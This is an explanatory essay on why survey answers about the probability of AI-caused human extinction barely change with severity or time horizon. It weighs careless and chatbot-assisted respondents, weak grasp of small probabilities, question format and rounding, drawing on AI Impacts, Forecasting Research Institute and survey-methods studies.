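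Many of these people answer in a pattern rather than at random. Before any screening, 7% of the sample said yes to at least 10 of 15 yes–no questions, many of which were about uncommon things. People whose written answers were nonsense or otherwise unusable also favoured Donald Trump over Kamala Harris by 29 points, although Pew had randomised the order of the candidates. In an earlier Pew study, which asked about the 2020 election, habitual yes-sayers had favoured Joe Biden by at least 34 points. Mercer suggests that many such respondents name whoever won. The percentages such people give may therefore not average 50%.

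Even a small share of bogus answers can badly distort survey estimates of rare events. Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults under 30 in an opt-in survey claimed to be licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. Pew's *Q&A* on bogus respondents therefore warns that opt-in polls can be about right on presidential approval and badly wrong on rare behaviours. Bogus answers can just as easily hide a sincere belief that AI extinction has a 1% chance.

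More recently, some respondents have begun to use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these respondents from software agents that complete surveys by themselves. One laboratory reported in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) that up to 45% of submissions contained answers that a chatbot had evidently shaped. The same paper cites Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), who found that up to 24% of people doing a crowdsourced task used a language model even when explicitly asked not to.

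Estimates of how many survey respondents are AI agents conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026) tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It found signs of agents in 11–16% of cases on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and in 1% or fewer on every other platform. The detected answers looked more like the work of old-fashioned bots than of chatbots, and careless humans were a much larger problem. But *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (2026) found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

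The two studies used different tests, and a person who pastes in a chatbot's answer might fail one and pass the other. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific, a survey research company, funded the study with the low figures and built the detection tool it used. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has warned about AI in surveys, objects that outsiders cannot test the tool.

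Whatever the true rate of machine-written answers, they are a weak explanation for why one person's answers barely change with severity or time horizon. Retraction Watch reports that three chatbots given the Prolific-funded team's survey scored better than humans on nearly all the team's measures of quality. A chatbot given "a tenth of humanity" and "everyone" together will probably assign the second a lower number. If many people consulted the same chatbot, its usual figure might appear unusually often in the results, but that is more of a concern for polls taken now than for the Expert Survey of October 2023.

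### What random answers do to a mean

Suppose a share *s* of respondents answer without regard to the question, and their answers average 50%, as whole percentages picked at random would. Everyone else has a mean of *p* per cent. Then:

reported mean = (1 − s) × p + 50 × s

If a tenth of people answer 50% whatever the risk, and the others' mean is 1%, the reported mean is 0.9 × 1 + 5, or 5.9%. If the others' mean for a second risk is 4%, the reported mean is 0.9 × 4 + 5, or 8.6%. The people who tried rated the second risk four times as likely as the first, on average, but the reported means differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

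| Share answering at random | Mean reported when the true mean is 1% | Mean reported when the true mean is 4% | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 4% | 4 | 3 |
| 5% | 3.45% | 6.3% | 1.8 | 2.85 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 8.6% | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 20% | 10.8% | 13.2% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Random answers add the same amount to both means, which pulls their ratio toward 1 but barely shrinks the gap in percentage points. Judged by ratios, responses will therefore look flat in any survey about small risks that includes random answers. Using the gap avoids most of this problem, but a real gap of three points is hard to detect when individual answers range from 0 to 100%.

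The formula assumes that careless answers average 50%. If careless people all write 5% because it looks sensible, the reported means are 1.4% and 4.1%, and the ratio is still almost three. If they tend to write high numbers, as people who habitually say yes might, the ratio shrinks further than in the table. Some people write 50% to mean that they don't know, which has the same effect on the mean even if they have thought hard.

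The AI researchers' mean answers were 16.2% with no time limit and 14.4% with the 100-year limit. If a tenth of each group had answered at random, the means for everyone else would be about 12.4% and 10.4%, which are still close together. A quarter would have to have answered at random for the mean among the rest to be twice as high with no limit (about 4.9%) as with the 100-year limit (about 2.5%). That is more than twice the typical rate of careless answering, and AI researchers are probably less careless than most groups.

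Random answers could explain more of another difference. When respondents divide 100% among five outcomes, random answers average 20% for each, compared with 50% for extinction. So even if everyone who tried gave "extremely bad" and extinction the same probability, the mean for extinction would be higher by 30 × s points, where s is the share of people answering at random. The actual difference was 7.2 points. If 10% of people answered at random, that would account for 3 of those points, and 24% would account for all of them.

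Careless respondents don't seem to be the main reason for the public's high mean either. Rethink Priorities' sample gave a mean of 26% for extinction by 2100. If 18% of the sample had answered at random, the same share that failed Pew's trap questions, the mean among the rest would still be about 21%.

### Why the median hardly moves

A median depends on how many answers lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. Suppose 90 people answer sincerely: 30 write less than 5%, 40 write exactly 5%, and 20 write more. Ten others answer at random, and all happen to give answers above 5%. The median is 5% with or without them. If the sincere answers average 10% and the random ones average 50%, including the random ones raises the mean from 10% to 14%.

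More generally, if a tenth of the answers are random and all of them are high, about 56% of the sincere respondents are at or below the reported median, instead of 50%. That matters only if sincere answers change sharply around the middle, and the AI researchers' answers don't seem to. When AI Impacts checked what would happen if its least concerned respondents had dropped out, it found that the 45th percentile of the extinction answers was also 5%, like the median. If a tenth of the researchers had written high numbers at random, the median of the rest would be at about that percentile, so it would still be 5%.

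Random answering also can't easily make two different medians equal. If everyone who was trying answered 1% to one question and 4% to another, the medians would stay at 1% and 4% until about half the sample answered at random.

### The researchers' equal medians

Copying is no better an explanation. AI Impacts showed each researcher only one of the three extinction questions, so those who saw the 100-year limit had no earlier answer to the unlimited question to copy, and they could not know what the others had written.

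Respondents could have copied an answer from elsewhere in the survey. The question about "extremely bad" outcomes came near the beginning and the extinction question at the end, so a tired researcher might have remembered writing 5% and written it again. If most people had done that, the 100-year and unlimited medians would match even though each person saw only one version. But the means for all three extinction questions would then have been close to 9%, the mean for "extremely bad". All three were above 14%, so many researchers clearly did not carry their number over, though some may have.

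A more promising version of the low-effort explanation is that many people independently settle on the same safe-looking number. Even a minority of respondents can keep the median unchanged this way. Suppose 30% of each group write 5% without thinking, and the time limit affects everyone else's answers. In the unlimited group, 25% of all respondents give less than 5% and 45% give more, while in the 100-year group 40% give less and 30% give more. Both medians are 5%. The control question's median of 10% doesn't rule this out, because strong satisficers look for hints in the wording, and "human inability to control" AI sounds more ominous than "future AI advances". However, a researcher who thought carefully and then rounded to 5% would give the same answer, so a cluster of answers at 5% doesn't by itself show who was trying.

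Defenders of the survey can reply that respondents had good reason to try, since they were paid $50 for about 15 minutes' work. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a main question answered it. This is good evidence that people did not quit when they reached the questions about extinction, and that few took the easy option of leaving an answer blank.

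Finishing the survey is weak evidence that respondents thought hard about their answers. Any number counts as an answer, and bogus respondents in opt-in polls finish surveys too, to get paid. Attention also varies within a single questionnaire, as Ertuna and colleagues point out, so a researcher might think carefully about when AI will write bestselling novels and then spend five seconds on human extinction. The extinction question was one of the hardest, and it came last. Studies disagree about whether people settle for good-enough answers more often towards the end of a survey, but if they do, the answers to this question would be affected.

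Who the respondents were is better evidence of effort. AI Impacts wrote to published researchers individually, so nobody could sign up under several names to collect rewards, which makes Pew's 18% a poor guide to how many were careless. On Krosnick's account, people who are good at complex reasoning and know the subject should also satisfice less. But researchers can know how to build AI without having thought about whether it will kill everyone, and some of these respondents said they had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

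Researchers who had thought about the subject only "a little" or "very little" also gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, while those who had thought about it a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If low effort were producing the 5%, people with more practice and interest should move away from it. But this comparison combines the different extinction questions, so it bears on the size of the number, not on whether the time limit changed it. AI Impacts' released data might settle that, if they show how much thought each person had given the subject. If low effort is the explanation, the 100-year limit should have lowered the answers of those who had thought a lot about the subject and made little difference to the rest.

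## Can people tell one very small probability from another?

A respondent who tries hard may still write 5% for both the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone, if 5% is her figure for "very unlikely". Her answers then don't change with severity, and they are also far higher than what she believes. Either fault can occur without the other. There is good evidence that people's stated probabilities of rare disasters can be far from the right level, but much weaker evidence that a poor grasp of small numbers keeps those probabilities from changing with severity or time horizon.

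### Converting between percentages and odds

In *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale Among Highly Educated Samples*, Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) gave 463 people aged 40 or over a short test of numeracy, or skill with numbers such as percentages and odds. Between 16% and 20% got the easiest questions wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. Only about a fifth could work out that if a sweepstake offers a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning a car, 0.1% of the tickets win.

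People who can't turn 1 in 1,000 into 0.1% will struggle to report a belief of that size in a percentage box. They might write 1%, write 0.1 without being sure it is right, or give up and write 0. But they may still know that 1 in 1,000 is less than 1 in 100, and at least four-fifths of them could put simple risks in order. To give different answers for "a tenth of humanity" and "everyone", they only need to know which number is smaller and roughly how much smaller.

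More recent British figures also suggest that middling numeracy is common. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) scored adults from 1 to 8 on several numeracy tests combined. In their largest survey, of 2,500 people matched to the national population by age and sex, about half scored 4 or less and 9% got the top score. The combined score doesn't show how many people could handle percentages below 1%.

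AI researchers should do much better than either group because they routinely work with probabilities. If their answers also barely change with severity or time horizon, it is unlikely to be because they fail to convert odds into percentages.

### Reading proportions below 1%

A person can know the rules of conversion and still have little sense of how small 0.1% is. Cohen, Ferrell and Johnson (2002), in *What Very Small Numbers Mean*, tested this by showing 80 psychology students screens of 50,000 black and white dots, of which between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 were white. The white dots stayed up for two seconds, too briefly to count. Half the students then typed the proportion of white dots as a decimal, such as 0.002, and the other half filled in the blank in "1 in __". Each student did this 150 times.

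The estimates rose with the true proportion, and a power function described them best:

estimate = *a* × (true proportion)^*b*

Here *a* sets the general level of a person's answers, and *b* measures how strongly they respond to differences. A tenfold difference on the screen produces a tenfold difference in the answers if *b* is 1, and no difference if *b* is 0. *b* averaged about 1.17 for decimals and 0.63 for "1 in x", so a tenfold difference on the screen became a 15-fold difference in decimals and a fourfold difference in "1 in x".

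The students' average curves imply these typical answers:

| True share of white dots | Typical decimal answer | Typical "1 in x" answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (0.0001) | 0.0004 | 1 in 810 |
| 1 in 1,000 (0.001) | 0.006 | 1 in 190 |
| 1 in 100 (0.01) | 0.09 | 1 in 46 |

All of these answers were 2 to 12 times too high. They also depended on the format. For screens with 1% white dots, the decimal answers were about four times as high as the "1 in x" answers, but for the sparsest screens they were only about a third as high. Still, the answers rose with the share of white dots in both formats. Even in the "1 in x" format, which shrank the differences, students' answers were about 18 times as high for 1 in 100 as for 1 in 10,000.

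In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues reversed the task. Students read a proportion and then added white dots to a black screen until it seemed to match. They again added too many, but students who read "1 in x" figures responded almost fully to differences, with an average *b* of 1.02. Those who read decimals had an average of 0.80, about the same as students who simply tried to copy a screen they had just seen (0.78). Of the 112 students, four added fewer dots when the proportion was higher, and five showed no pattern at all. So perhaps one student in twelve didn't understand these numbers or wasn't trying.

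Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman (2001), in *Making Low Probabilities Useful*, studied a case closer to a survey about human extinction from AI, where people have no dots to look at. They told people how likely a serious accident at a chemical plant was and asked how risky the plant seemed. People barely distinguished a chance of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. To tell these apart, they needed fairly rich descriptions of other dangers for comparison, such as car accidents, that had known probabilities and that they already had feelings about.

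This is the best evidence that people can be unmoved by differences between tiny risks. But the people in these experiments were given a number and had to react to it, whereas survey respondents start with a feeling and have to choose a number. The risks were also far smaller than the ones people report for AI. A respondent who literally means 5% is thinking of 1 in 20 and must decide whether extinction deserves 1 in 40 or 1 in 200, which are chances people encounter in card games and medical leaflets. Confusion about tiny risks can explain why her answer barely changes only if her 5% stands for something much smaller.

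### The same people, half a million times lower

A survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament suggests that it sometimes does. The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific and asked for the probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between the medians of the tournament's superforecasters and its experts. On these numbers alone, an online survey would seem to be an adequate substitute for the months-long tournament.

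In an interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director, Ezra Karger, says his team suspected that people who give a low percentage often can't tell 2% from 1 in 300,000. So the team went back to the same respondents and showed them ten events with known probabilities. For example, a tossed coin lands tails 1 time in 2, lightning kills about 1 person in 300,000, and a random newborn has a 1 in 10 million chance of becoming president of the United States. The respondents then estimated the probability of extinction by filling in the x in "1 in x".

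| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in x", after the examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The typical respondent first thought AI extinction about as likely as drawing one particular card from a deck, then less likely than a random baby becoming president. The institute supplied no arguments or news about AI between the two answers.

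Karger compares this to an exchange, which he paraphrases, between a *New York Times* journalist and Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. Asked for her probability that AI would cause human extinction, Khan said that she had to be an optimist and would lean towards a lower risk. The journalist asked whether that meant zero, and she said no, maybe 15%. Khan seems to have offered this as a reassuring number, although a 15% chance that everyone dies would horrify someone who thinks in probabilities.

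It is doubtful that the graduates believed the 1 in 30 million figure all along. The tournament's superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 from natural causes alone at about 1 in 23,000. The graduates' "1 in x" figure for extinction from *all* causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, is about 650 times lower. The superforecasters may be wrong about nature, but it seems more likely that most graduates had no definite probability in mind on either occasion. They had a sense that extinction was very unlikely, and they looked for a number to express that.

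A further round of the survey supports this. When the institute removed the lowest of its examples and asked people again, several of them chose the lowest number still on the list. Karger is unsure whether they had a very poor sense of the odds or were using the lowest number to say that the risk is tiny.

Someone who always picks the lowest number on offer will give the same answer for the death of a tenth of humanity and for the death of everyone, whatever she thinks of their relative chances. On a scale of whole percentages, she would pick 0 or 1. The most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll on AI extinction was about 1%, and some of those respondents may well have been picking the lowest number. Unchanging answers of 5% are harder to explain this way, because 5% isn't the bottom of any scale that these surveys used.

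### Was it the format or the examples?

The institute changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so its survey can't show which of the two lowered the answers. It also asked the same people twice. Respondents who gave a percentage, then saw a list of very rare events and were asked to answer again, could reasonably suspect that their first number was too high.

*Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) helps to separate the two changes. It reports three experiments on how people estimate rare hazards. Some participants answered in the form "1 in x" and others in forms such as "x in 100,000". Some also saw a risk ladder in the first experiment, or a set of comparison risks in the other two, while others saw neither. A risk ladder is a chart that lists familiar risks in order of probability, so that people can place a new one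 among them.

The format strongly affected the size of people's estimates, and the comparisons did not weaken this effect. If people had known roughly how likely a hazard was and had only needed help putting it into numbers, the comparisons should have brought the estimates from different formats closer together. The comparisons also did not make people's numbers agree better with their ratings of the same risks on other scales. They did reduce gross overestimates of rare events but changed estimates for more common hazards less, so the answers covered a wider range.

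So both changes probably helped to lower the graduates' answers. The new format would have made a difference even without examples, and the examples would have pulled down the highest guesses. How much each contributed is unknown. Format alone seems unlikely to have caused a 600,000-fold drop, since Cohen and colleagues' two groups of students, looking at the same dots, never differed by much more than a factor of four. But those students could see what they were estimating, and format may matter much more when people have nothing to look at.

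Expressing a risk as "1 in so many" doesn't always make it seem smaller, either. When Freeman and colleagues told people about their chance of dying from COVID-19, the risk seemed higher as an expected number of deaths out of 10,000 than as a percentage, though the effects in their experiments were generally small. People also found the odds of unrelated dangers less helpful to see than the COVID-19 risks of other kinds of people. Reading a probability and producing one are different tasks, and a format that lowers people's estimates may not lower their alarm.

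A cleaner experiment would randomly assign people to four groups, using either percentages or "1 in x", with or without examples. To help explain why probabilities barely change with severity or date, it would also have to vary at least one of them, which the follow-up survey did not do.

### Does a researcher's 5% mean far less?

The median answer in Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers was also 5%. In the AI Impacts *FAQ* of October 2025, she considers whether the respondents might have meant something like 0.01% or less. She thinks this possibility deserves attention but is unlikely to be a big problem, and gives four reasons.

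Grace's most direct argument is that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels they should enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. She adds that many of the 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent, but that this hardly matters, because correcting them would not change the median and would lower the mean by at most one percentage point, even if everyone had answered 1%.

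Grace's argument is convincing about people who have a tiny number in mind, but the graduates' answers are a problem for it. Their median was 2% for AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, yet most of them later gave odds of one in millions. If they had been thinking of 1 in 15 million all along, by Grace's reasoning they should have written 0. Presumably they had no number in mind and wrote 5% because it sounded suitably low. Khan's 15% looks like the same thing. Grace's argument rules out a rounding mistake, but it doesn't rule out that people have only a vague feeling that something is unlikely until somebody asks them for a number.

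Grace also asks what higher answers would mean if 5% means less than 1%. Would 10% mean less than 2%, and what would 50% mean? Many researchers gave such higher numbers, and it would be strange if they too were trying to express a tiny probability. It would also be strange if a large group really believed the risk was above 10% while hardly anyone believed it was around 5%.

A made-up example shows how common this confusion would have to be to lower the median a lot. Suppose 35% of researchers wrote less than 5%, 20% wrote exactly 5%, and 45% wrote more, so the median is 5%. If only those who wrote exactly 5% meant one in a million, the median would fall to one of the higher answers below 5%, perhaps 3%. If everyone who wrote 5% or less meant one in a million, they would make up 55% of the group, so the median would fall to one in a million, while the mean would fall by less than three percentage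 points.

So inflation would distort the median only if it affected nearly all of the low answers. Researchers would then be split between people who see a serious danger and people who see practically none, with few in between. Grace finds this implausible, and it probably is for a group of thousands. But a smaller group did split this way. The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and the concerned ones gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 25%, while the sceptics gave it 0.1%. The institute chose the two groups because their views were far apart, so their answers are weak evidence of how opinion is spread among researchers in general.

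She next argues that the drop is extreme and surprising and, as far as she knows, has been found only once. She adds that even if it proved common among highly quantitative people, the lower answers would still have to be shown to be more reliable. She is right on both counts. According to Rodriguez and Harris' interview with Karger, the institute had not tried the "1 in x" question on superforecasters or experts as of September 2024. The round with fewer examples doesn't count as a second case, because its participants came from the same survey. But only the size of the drop is unique. The risk-ladder experiments had already shown that the form of the question strongly affects estimates of rare events, so a smaller drop among researchers would not be very surprising.

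An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, expected question format to affect the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts had already formed views on these risks and superforecasters are more fluent in probability. That seems plausible, but the effect could still be large. If a change of format lowered the experts' 3% estimate for AI extinction only a hundredfold, the result would be 0.03%, and people would talk about the risk very differently.

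Finally, Grace argues that if people settled on much lower probabilities after encountering some low-probability events, researchers who had thought more about AI risk should already have done so. But their answers were no lower than other researchers'.

This is the weakest of the four. People who find AI frightening have more reason to think about it, so those who have thought a lot would tend to give high numbers even if thinking lowered everyone's estimate. And a researcher can spend years on the social effects of AI without comparing its dangers to lightning. The tournament is a more direct test because it recorded forecasts before and after months of discussion. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%. Karger cautions that news at the time may have contributed, and many experts dropped out. If the drop is real, careful thought lowers these estimates by a factor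 of two, not a million.

Together, Grace's arguments make it unlikely that the researchers' median really means one in a million. They don't show that it means one in twenty rather than one in fifty or one in two hundred, but she doesn't need them to. She describes the forecasts as rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable.

### The search for a better question

The institute has been looking for better ways to elicit low-probability forecasts. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, its request for advice on future tournaments, lists this as one of five topics for further study. In September 2024 Karger described a large experiment on the subject led by his collaborator Pavel Atanasov. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts of unlikely events than others, but the team had so far collected forecasts from only a few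 hundred people, and Karger did not know whether the result would last.

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction by 2100 in time to learn from it, so the plan is to start with questions that have known answers. Researchers can ask for the chance that lightning or a falling refrigerator will kill someone, vary how they ask, and see which version gets people closest to the truth. They can then move on to harder questions, such as the chance that lightning will kill a random person fifty years from now, for which past data still help, but less. Nobody knows whether a method that improves these estimates would also improve estimates of the risk from hostile machines.

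Karger tried the idea on his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez. Her first guess was that fewer than one American in a million dies of a bee or wasp sting. After he told her that about 1 in 300,000 die from lightning, she reasoned that stings probably kill more people and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. The right answer, according to Karger, is around 1 in 50,000. Thinking in "1 in x" had led her to a number at least 20 times too low, and the comparison raised it. This is only one person answering one question, but it suggests that an example of a rare event can correct estimates that are too low as well as those that are too high.

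The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* has since scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 of its 172 questions, covering subjects such as renewable energy and progress in AI. It compares groups of forecasters rather than ways of asking, so it doesn't show whether a percentage or a "1 in x" answer better reflects what people believe about extinction.

### Why a wrong level need not be flat

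Cohen and colleagues' equation separates how high someone's answers are (*a*) from how much they change with the actual probability (*b*). A person with a very high *a* overstates every small risk, but if her *b* is near 1, she will still give an event that is a tenth as likely about a tenth of the number. A poor grasp of small numbers would produce flat answers only if it brought *b* close to zero.

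The graduates' answers are the clearest evidence on this point, and they count against the explanation. Their medians changed by a factor of more than half a million between the two answer formats, so the numbers were almost meaningless as absolute probabilities. But in both formats they put extinction from AI below extinction from any cause, and by about the same proportion. The median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction from AI when they answered in percentages, and twice as high when they answered in "1 in x".

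The two medians differ, but many individuals may have given the same number to both questions, and seeing "any cause" and "AI" in one survey hints to respondents that their answers should differ. The two events also differ in cause, not in severity or date. Even so, this group expressed a difference between small risks twice, which is evidence against the view that people can't do so.

Respondents who are only weakly sensitive to differences between small probabilities would not give flat answers either. Cohen and colleagues' "1 in x" group was the less sensitive of the two, with a *b* of about 0.63. If someone with that sensitivity gave 5% to the death of a tenth of humanity, she would give about 3.2% to an event half as likely and about 1.2% to one a tenth as likely. Her answers would differ by less than they should, but the differences would still be clear.

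People who are comfortable with small numbers can change their answers a lot. In the institute's later project, the sceptics, who had spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject, gave AI extinction a 0.1% chance by 2100. They gave a 30% chance, 300 times higher, to a wider set of AI disasters over the next thousand years. The concerned group went from 25% to 40%. The second question named a milder outcome as well as a later date, so the increases have two causes.

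The explanation still applies to respondents who lump all small risks together. Such a respondent uses one figure, perhaps 1% or 5%, for every event she considers very unlikely. Her answers would barely change with severity or time horizon whether or not AI frightened her, though people who are poor with numbers may also rely more on their feelings. The survey respondents who chose the lowest number on the list seem to have done something like this. The institute has said only that there were several, so how common such people are is unknown.

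If people give flat answers largely because they lump small probabilities together, low answers should be flatter than high ones. Respondents who write 1% or 5% should often repeat their answer when the severity or time horizon changes, while those who write 30% should not, because 30% is well above the range where people confuse small numbers. There is no reason to expect this difference if worry is the cause, since a worried respondent could stick to 30% as easily as to 5%. The two groups of AI researchers had equal medians and slightly different means, as would happen if the 100-year limit had changed only the higher answers, but the difference in means is too small to be strong evidence. Comparing the upper and lower halves of the two groups in AI Impacts' released data would be a better test.

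## How much difference can rounding hide?

A respondent can understand small numbers and hold different beliefs about 2050 and 2100, yet write 5% for both because she answers only in round numbers. If she rounds to the nearest 5%, her beliefs can differ by up to a factor of three without changing her answer. They can't differ by a factor of ten unless both are so small that she writes 0. Rounding can be even more misleading for groups, because it makes the median stay at one round number as beliefs shift, then jump to another.

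### Answers pile up at round numbers

Survey researchers call this piling up "heaping". Some of the best evidence comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which surveys Americans over 50 every two years and includes questions about the percent chance of events in their own lives and in the economy. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari analysed the answers from 2002 to 2014 in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018). When interviewers asked for the chance of an economic depression in the United States within ten years, only 1.2% of replies were not multiples of 5.

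People are more exact about events they consider very unlikely or nearly certain. About half of the respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale (below 25% or above 75%) than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. Unrounded answers near the ends were most common for the question about the chance of paying at least $8,000 in medical expenses in the next year, where they made up only 7% of replies.

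People round more finely near the ends of the scale, which helps surveys about AI catastrophe a little because many of their answers are close to zero. But the rounding there is still coarse. On questions about the economy, the researchers classed 9% of people as rounding to the nearest 1 near the ends of the scale, 25% to the nearest 5 and 49% to the nearest 10. Another 8% gave almost no answers there except 0 and 100. AI researchers probably round less, since people with more education and higher cognitive scores gave finer answers.

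Rounding habits also differ between countries. In a bachelor's thesis, *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, Ying (2017) compared the American study with a similar European one. Among answers other than 0, 50 and 100, multiples of 10 were at least twice as common as numbers ending in 5 in the American study, and almost ten times as common on most questions in the European one. The American study's instructions may have encouraged round answers, because they used a 10% and an 80% chance of rain as examples.

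An answer of 10% can be much less precise than it looks. Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found that many answers that were multiples of 10, and most answers of 50%, were coarsely rounded.

### Turning an answer into an interval

One answer of 5% doesn't show how coarsely the person rounds, but her other answers may. Manski and Molinari (2010), in *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys*, proposed using them to work out her habit, and then treating each of her answers as a range of possible beliefs. The version that Giustinelli and colleagues developed works like this:

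1. Collect all the percentages a person has given on one subject, such as her finances, and separate those near the ends of the scale from those in the middle.
2. For each part of the scale, find the finest unit of rounding that at least two of her answers reveal. One answer is enough if she has been at least as exact on another subject.
3. Replace each answer with an interval one unit wide, centred on the answer.

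Suppose someone answers four questions about her finances with 5, 30, 60 and 85%. Her answers of 5 and 85 imply that she rounds to the nearest 5, or more finely, near the ends of the scale. In the middle, where she answered 30 and 60, we can infer only that she rounds to the nearest 10 or more finely. The method therefore replaces her 5% with the interval 2.5–7.5%, and her 30% with 25–35%. It assumes that her belief is somewhere in the interval, but not that it is near the centre.

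Manski and Molinari's original method could infer a rounding habit from one answer and applied it to the whole scale, so it would have converted her 30% to the interval 27.5–32.5%. Giustinelli and colleagues chose a stricter rule because an interval that is too narrow may leave out what the person believes, which is worse than the information lost when an interval is too wide.

All this depends on people's rounding habits being stable. Giustinelli and colleagues sorted respondents into seven categories, from those who answered nothing to those who used numbers such as 37%. Between 2002 and 2014, 39% of people stayed in the same category and 78% were in the same or a neighbouring one, a level of stability the researchers call remarkable.

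The agreement between people's rounding habits in 2002 and 2014 is less remarkable than it sounds, because most respondents fall into two neighbouring categories. One is for people whose most exact answers are multiples of 10, and the other is for people who also use numbers ending in 5. If the habits in the two years had been unrelated, about 29% of people would still have been in the same category both times, and about 69% would have been in the same or a neighbouring one. On the other hand, a single answer of 15% can move someone from one category to the other, so some of the apparent instability is noise. *Tail and center rounding of probabilistic expectations* (2022), the journal version of the paper, also reports that the method held up when the researchers tested it on answers from 2016.

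Most polls about AI ask too few questions for this method. The Health and Retirement Study averaged 107 answers per person. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI comes closer, because it asked about half its respondents for the probability that AI would reach each of four milestones by each of three dates. Those twelve percentages could show which researchers use numbers like 3% and which use only multiples of ten. If the 100-year limit affects extinction estimates but rounding hides the effect, the effect should be easiest to see among the researchers who round least.

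### Why people round

Rounding hides a difference only if the person had two different beliefs. Manski and Molinari suggested that people might round to keep their answers simple, or to convey that they only partly know what they think. People who round for the second reason may not have an exact belief inside the interval.

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, asked people directly. In its July 2024 survey, households divided 100% among possible ranges of inflation over the next twelve months. Dovern and Glas (2025), in *Uncertainty and Rounding in Expectation Surveys*, report that 92% of them used only multiples of 5, and 71% only multiples of 10. Anyone who had used at least one multiple of 5 was then asked for the main reason:

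| Main reason for giving round numbers | Share of 2,174 households |
|---|---|
| They reflect my actual expectations | 41% |
| I wanted to simplify my answer | 24% |
| I was uncertain about my answer | 14% |
| I wanted to save time | 7% |
| Unfamiliar with probability or with inflation | 6% |
| Would rather not have answered, or another reason | 8% |

If the 41% are right about themselves, they believe the round numbers they gave, and those who gave the same number twice believe the two probabilities are equal. Rounding in the strict sense best describes the 24% who simplified. But people don't always know why they gave an answer, and Dovern and Glas acknowledge that some may have been justifying their numbers after the fact. People are also more familiar with inflation than with human extinction, so uncertainty may be a more common reason for round answers about AI.

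Dovern and Glas conclude that rounding by itself is not a reliable measure of uncertainty. In the German data, households that gave more round probabilities did tend to be more uncertain about inflation, judging by how widely they spread their probabilities. But people who said they had rounded *because* they were uncertain were no more uncertain than the other rounders. Earlier research found that professional forecasters who rounded were less uncertain than those who didn't. However, Dovern and Glas also cite a laboratory experiment in which uncertainty made people round more.

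Rounding also varies with how the survey is conducted. *Video in Survey Interviews* found that more people gave at least one rounded answer to a live interviewer on video than in a web survey. The paper treats rounding as a sign of less thoughtful answering, so rounding overlaps with low effort as an explanation.

Giustinelli and colleagues suggest letting people who only partly know what they think answer with a range. A respondent who gives "1 to 10%" for both 2050 and 2100 shows that her beliefs are too vague to compare, which she would not show by writing 5% twice.

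### What a single 5% can stand for

Suppose a respondent does have exact beliefs and rounds them to the nearest 5. These are four pairs of beliefs she might hold, and what she would write:

| Belief for 2050 | Belief for 2100 | Second belief ÷ first | Her answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7% | 2.3 | 5% and 5% |
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 0% and 10% |
| 7% | 8% | 1.1 | 5% and 10% |
| 0.02% | 2% | 100 | 0% and 0% |

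In the first row, her belief more than doubles but her answer stays the same. In the second, the difference is too big for rounding to hide.

The limit follows from the width of the interval. If she answers *r* and rounds to the nearest *w*, her belief is between *r* − *w*/2 and *r* + *w*/2. The largest ratio that two equal answers can hide is therefore:

(*r* + *w*/2) ÷ (*r* − *w*/2)

For an answer of 5% rounded to the nearest 5, this ratio is 7.5 ÷ 2.5, or 3. For 10% rounded to the nearest 5, it is about 1.7. It can't exceed 3 for any answer above zero, because the answer (*r*) is then at least one rounding unit (*w*). Rounding to an uneven set of numbers can hide somewhat more. If someone always gives the closest of 0, 1, 10 or 50%, an answer of 10% could mean anything from 5.5% to 30%.

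Rounding can hide a factor of three, which is enough to matter. A respondent who answers 5% for both the death of a tenth of humanity and the death of everyone might believe the probabilities are 7.5% and 2.5%. She would then think that two out of three such catastrophes stop short of extinction, which is an ordinary view.

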